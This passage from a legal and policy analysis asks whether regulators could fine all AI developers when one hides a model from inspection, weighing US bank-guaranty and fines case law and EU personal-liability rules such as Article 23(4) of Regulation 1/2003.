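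The same excuse is more useful against hidden models. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the residual penalty costs B an expected $45m, so B would not spend $50m searching alone. But it would spend $10m on its share of a joint inspection to escape the fine, and the inspector would then provide the deterrent instead of the fine.

American bank regulation is more flexible. The FDIC's *Waiver of Cross-Guarantee Liability* (2019) explains when the federal deposit insurer will not make a bank pay for the failure of another bank under the same control. The FDIC may waive or reduce the charge if the paying bank is solvent, well managed and viable. It generally refuses if directors or executives who contributed materially to the failure still work there. It also avoids charges that would cause a larger loss to the insurance fund. An AI regulator could use similar tests to avoid ruining a peer,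 but applying them takes time. The FDIC's guidelines allow 60 days for its regional office and 75 for Washington, so B might wait four and a half months to learn whether it owed $450m.

### Fining companies that did nothing wrong

B may have no hidden models, know nothing about A's and answer every summons. It would still lose $450m, and its employees and shareholders would bear the cost. People ordinarily think a penalty should follow from something its target did or failed to do. Defenders of group liability can respond by appealing to consent, benefit or control.

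Consent is a convincing justification for joint liability when members can decline. Partners in a law firm accept some responsibility for one another because they chose to go into business together. Under a compulsory rule, B could avoid responsibility for A only by leaving the industry. A developer that entered after the law took effect would at least have known the terms, but one that had already spent $50bn on data centres could hardly leave.

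Shared benefit better justifies modest contributions. All five developers gain if customers trust audited models, so they can fairly share the cost of inspectors. A's refusal brings the others no such benefit and may take customers away from them, so B appears to receive nothing in exchange for a $450m fine.

Control, where it exists, is the strongest justification for holding one company liable for another's failure. A parent company can order a subsidiary to open its records, so the parent is partly at fault if they stay closed. Developer B has no comparable power over developer A. If B rents computers to A and ignores the regulator's order to suspend service, the regulator can fine B for that without relying on a theory of collective responsibility.

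### American law on contributions and fines

American courts have been far more willing to make competitors contribute to a fund than to punish them for one another's conduct. The leading example is Oklahoma's guaranty law, which charged every state bank 1% of its average deposits. A later act raised the figure to 5%. Noble State Bank objected that it was solvent and did not want the fund's help. Justice Holmes conceded that the law might take the bank's property "to pay debts of a failing rival in business". He still upheld the law, because a public benefit can justify a comparatively small taking and a share in mutual protection can be enough compensation.

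On the same day, the Court upheld two similar funds. In *Shallenberger v. First State Bank of Holstein* (1911), the Nebraska law restricted banking to corporations formed under that law. In *Assaria State Bank v. Dolley* (1911), the Kansas law gave banks incentives to join voluntarily. The Court therefore allowed both compulsory and voluntary membership. The rulings did not guarantee that the funds would work, and Oklahoma abolished its own in 1923 after heavy losses.

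*Chicago v. Sturges* (1911) went further, upholding an Illinois law that made cities compensate people whose property a mob had damaged, even if the city could not have prevented the violence. The Court found no breach of due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary loss of property. The law closely resembles the medieval hundred's duty to compensate a robbery victim, and in both cases the injured person received the money.

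The harshest modern example is *Branch v. United States* (1995), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Maine National Bank was healthy and worth about $65m. Its parent company also owned the Bank of New England, which failed in January 1991. Under a 1989 law, the FDIC charged the Maine bank more than $1bn for the expected loss, then later reduced the charge to about $99m. The bank could not pay, and the government closed it. The court held that this was not an unconstitutional taking, even though the charge had consumed everything the bank had.

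The court relied on the connection between the two banks. Their parent gained from owning several banks and had some control over whether each succeeded. Without the rule, the parent might also have protected its good banks and left the bad ones to the insurance fund. The court contrasted sister banks with unrelated banks, which had done nothing to cause the loss. *Branch* would support charging A's parent or subsidiaries for A's failure to produce a model, but it gives little support for charging competitors such as B to E, which are in the position of the unrelated banks.

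The law also limits what members can be made to contribute. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not charge a company for retired miners' health care decades after the company had left coal mining. The justices in the majority disagreed about the legal grounds, but all objected to the severe retroactive burden. A levy on AI developers would be legally safest if it were modest, applied only to future failures, and paid for something that benefited the members, such as inspections.

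A fine faces a different test under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government sought to take all of the $357,144 in cash that a man had failed to report when he was leaving the country. The Supreme Court refused because the sum was grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence that had caused little harm. A could use that case to attack a very large fine for a missed deadline, though hiding a dangerous model is far more serious. B could argue more simply that it committed no offence against which to measure the fine. In 1989 the Court left open whether the ban on excessive fines protects corporations at all.

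Two other cases show that innocence is not always a complete defence. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Court let the state confiscate a car that a man had used for a meeting with a prostitute, although his wife owned half of it and did not know what he had done. Congress later gave innocent owners a defence in most federal cases. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a company warehouse because he had the authority to deal with them. It accepted that a manager who could not have prevented a violation would have a defence. B can argue that its position is different from both, because it did not share the model with A or manage the people who hid it.

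Due process also gives B a right to contest the fine. B might argue that A did produce the right model, or that A's excuse was genuine. The evidence would be full of A's trade secrets, which the regulator could not freely show to a competitor. Independent lawyers could review it for B, but every group fine would then add several sets of lawyers to one dispute.

### European law and the notaries' case

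The EU's courts have considered a case in which a regulator fined members of a group as well as the group itself. The Lithuanian Chamber of Notaries had set its members' fees at the top of an official range. Lithuania's competition authority fined the chamber, and it also fined the eight notaries on its governing body because it read national law as not allowing a large enough fine on the chamber alone.

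The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against those individual fines in January 2024. Under the principle of personal liability, an authority may punish only those responsible for an infringement, and the need for deterrence does not change that. The notaries appeared to have acted only as members of the governing body. Lithuania's Competition Council (2024) reported that a national court then confirmed the cancellation of their fines.

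B, C, D and E would have an even stronger case than the notaries, who sat on the body that set the fees. The ruling interpreted competition law, so it does not automatically limit what the EU could put in an AI statute. But personal liability is a general principle, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires proportionate penalties. In a data protection case from December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities may fine an organisation only for an intentional or negligent breach. An automatic fine on a careful peer would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

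Control can satisfy the requirement of personal responsibility. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice presumed that a parent company decisively influences the conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns, unless the parent proves otherwise. The AI Act could safely extend A's liability to its parent on that basis, but not to B.

EU law does have one rule that makes competitors pay a fine they did not individually incur. It is Article 23(4) of Regulation 1/2003, the main regulation on enforcing competition law, as EUR-Lex (2009), the EU's legal database, publishes it. It applies when a trade association has broken competition law, the fine takes account of its members' turnover, and the association cannot pay. Collection then proceeds in stages:

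- The association must ask its members for contributions.
- If they do not pay in time, the European Commission can collect from firms whose representatives sat on the association's decision-making bodies.
- If money is still missing, the Commission can collect from any member that was active in the affected market.
- A firm escapes if it did not carry out the unlawful decision and either did not know of it or actively distanced itself before the investigation began.
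- No firm pays more than 10% of its yearly turnover.

The rule has spread beyond Regulation 1/2003. The article on *Fines and Periodic Penalty Payments* in a 2019 directive requires member states to make insolvent associations call on their members in the same way. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, includes a similar power. Prighter's *Recital 87* explains that this power is meant to ensure the Commission can collect its fines. The AI Act has no equivalent for developers.

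A legislature could try to follow this approach for AI by creating an association of the five developers and requiring it to check that each member's list of models was complete. If the association neglected that duty, the regulator could fine it up to 3% of the five firms' combined turnover of $200bn, or $6bn. The fine would punish the association's own failure, so it would fit the principle of personal liability better than a direct fine on B.

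The excuse in Article 23(4) suits a cartel, where the association has made an unlawful decision that members can follow or reject. But if A hides a model by itself, there is no such decision, and the other members will say they knew nothing. The regulator would probably have to excuse all of them and collect from A alone. Removing the excuse would again mean punishing careful firms, and a court might then cancel the fine.

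The purpose of the payment matters in Europe too. The European Commission says competition fines are meant to punish and deter, and it pays them into the general EU budget without earmarking them. Money from B's fine would therefore not pay for an inspection of A. A yearly levy to fund inspectors would be easier to defend, because it would be based on the cost of inspections and B would owe it whether or not A had done anything wrong.

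Regulation 1/2003 also lets the Commission charge a firm up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it refuses an inspection. The AI Act has no such penalty, which could be applied without a group. For A, the maximum would be about $5.5m a day, twice its daily gain if that gain came evenly over three years. If A received the whole gain at once, it would lose money only after paying the daily penalty for about eleven months on top of the $1.2bn fine.
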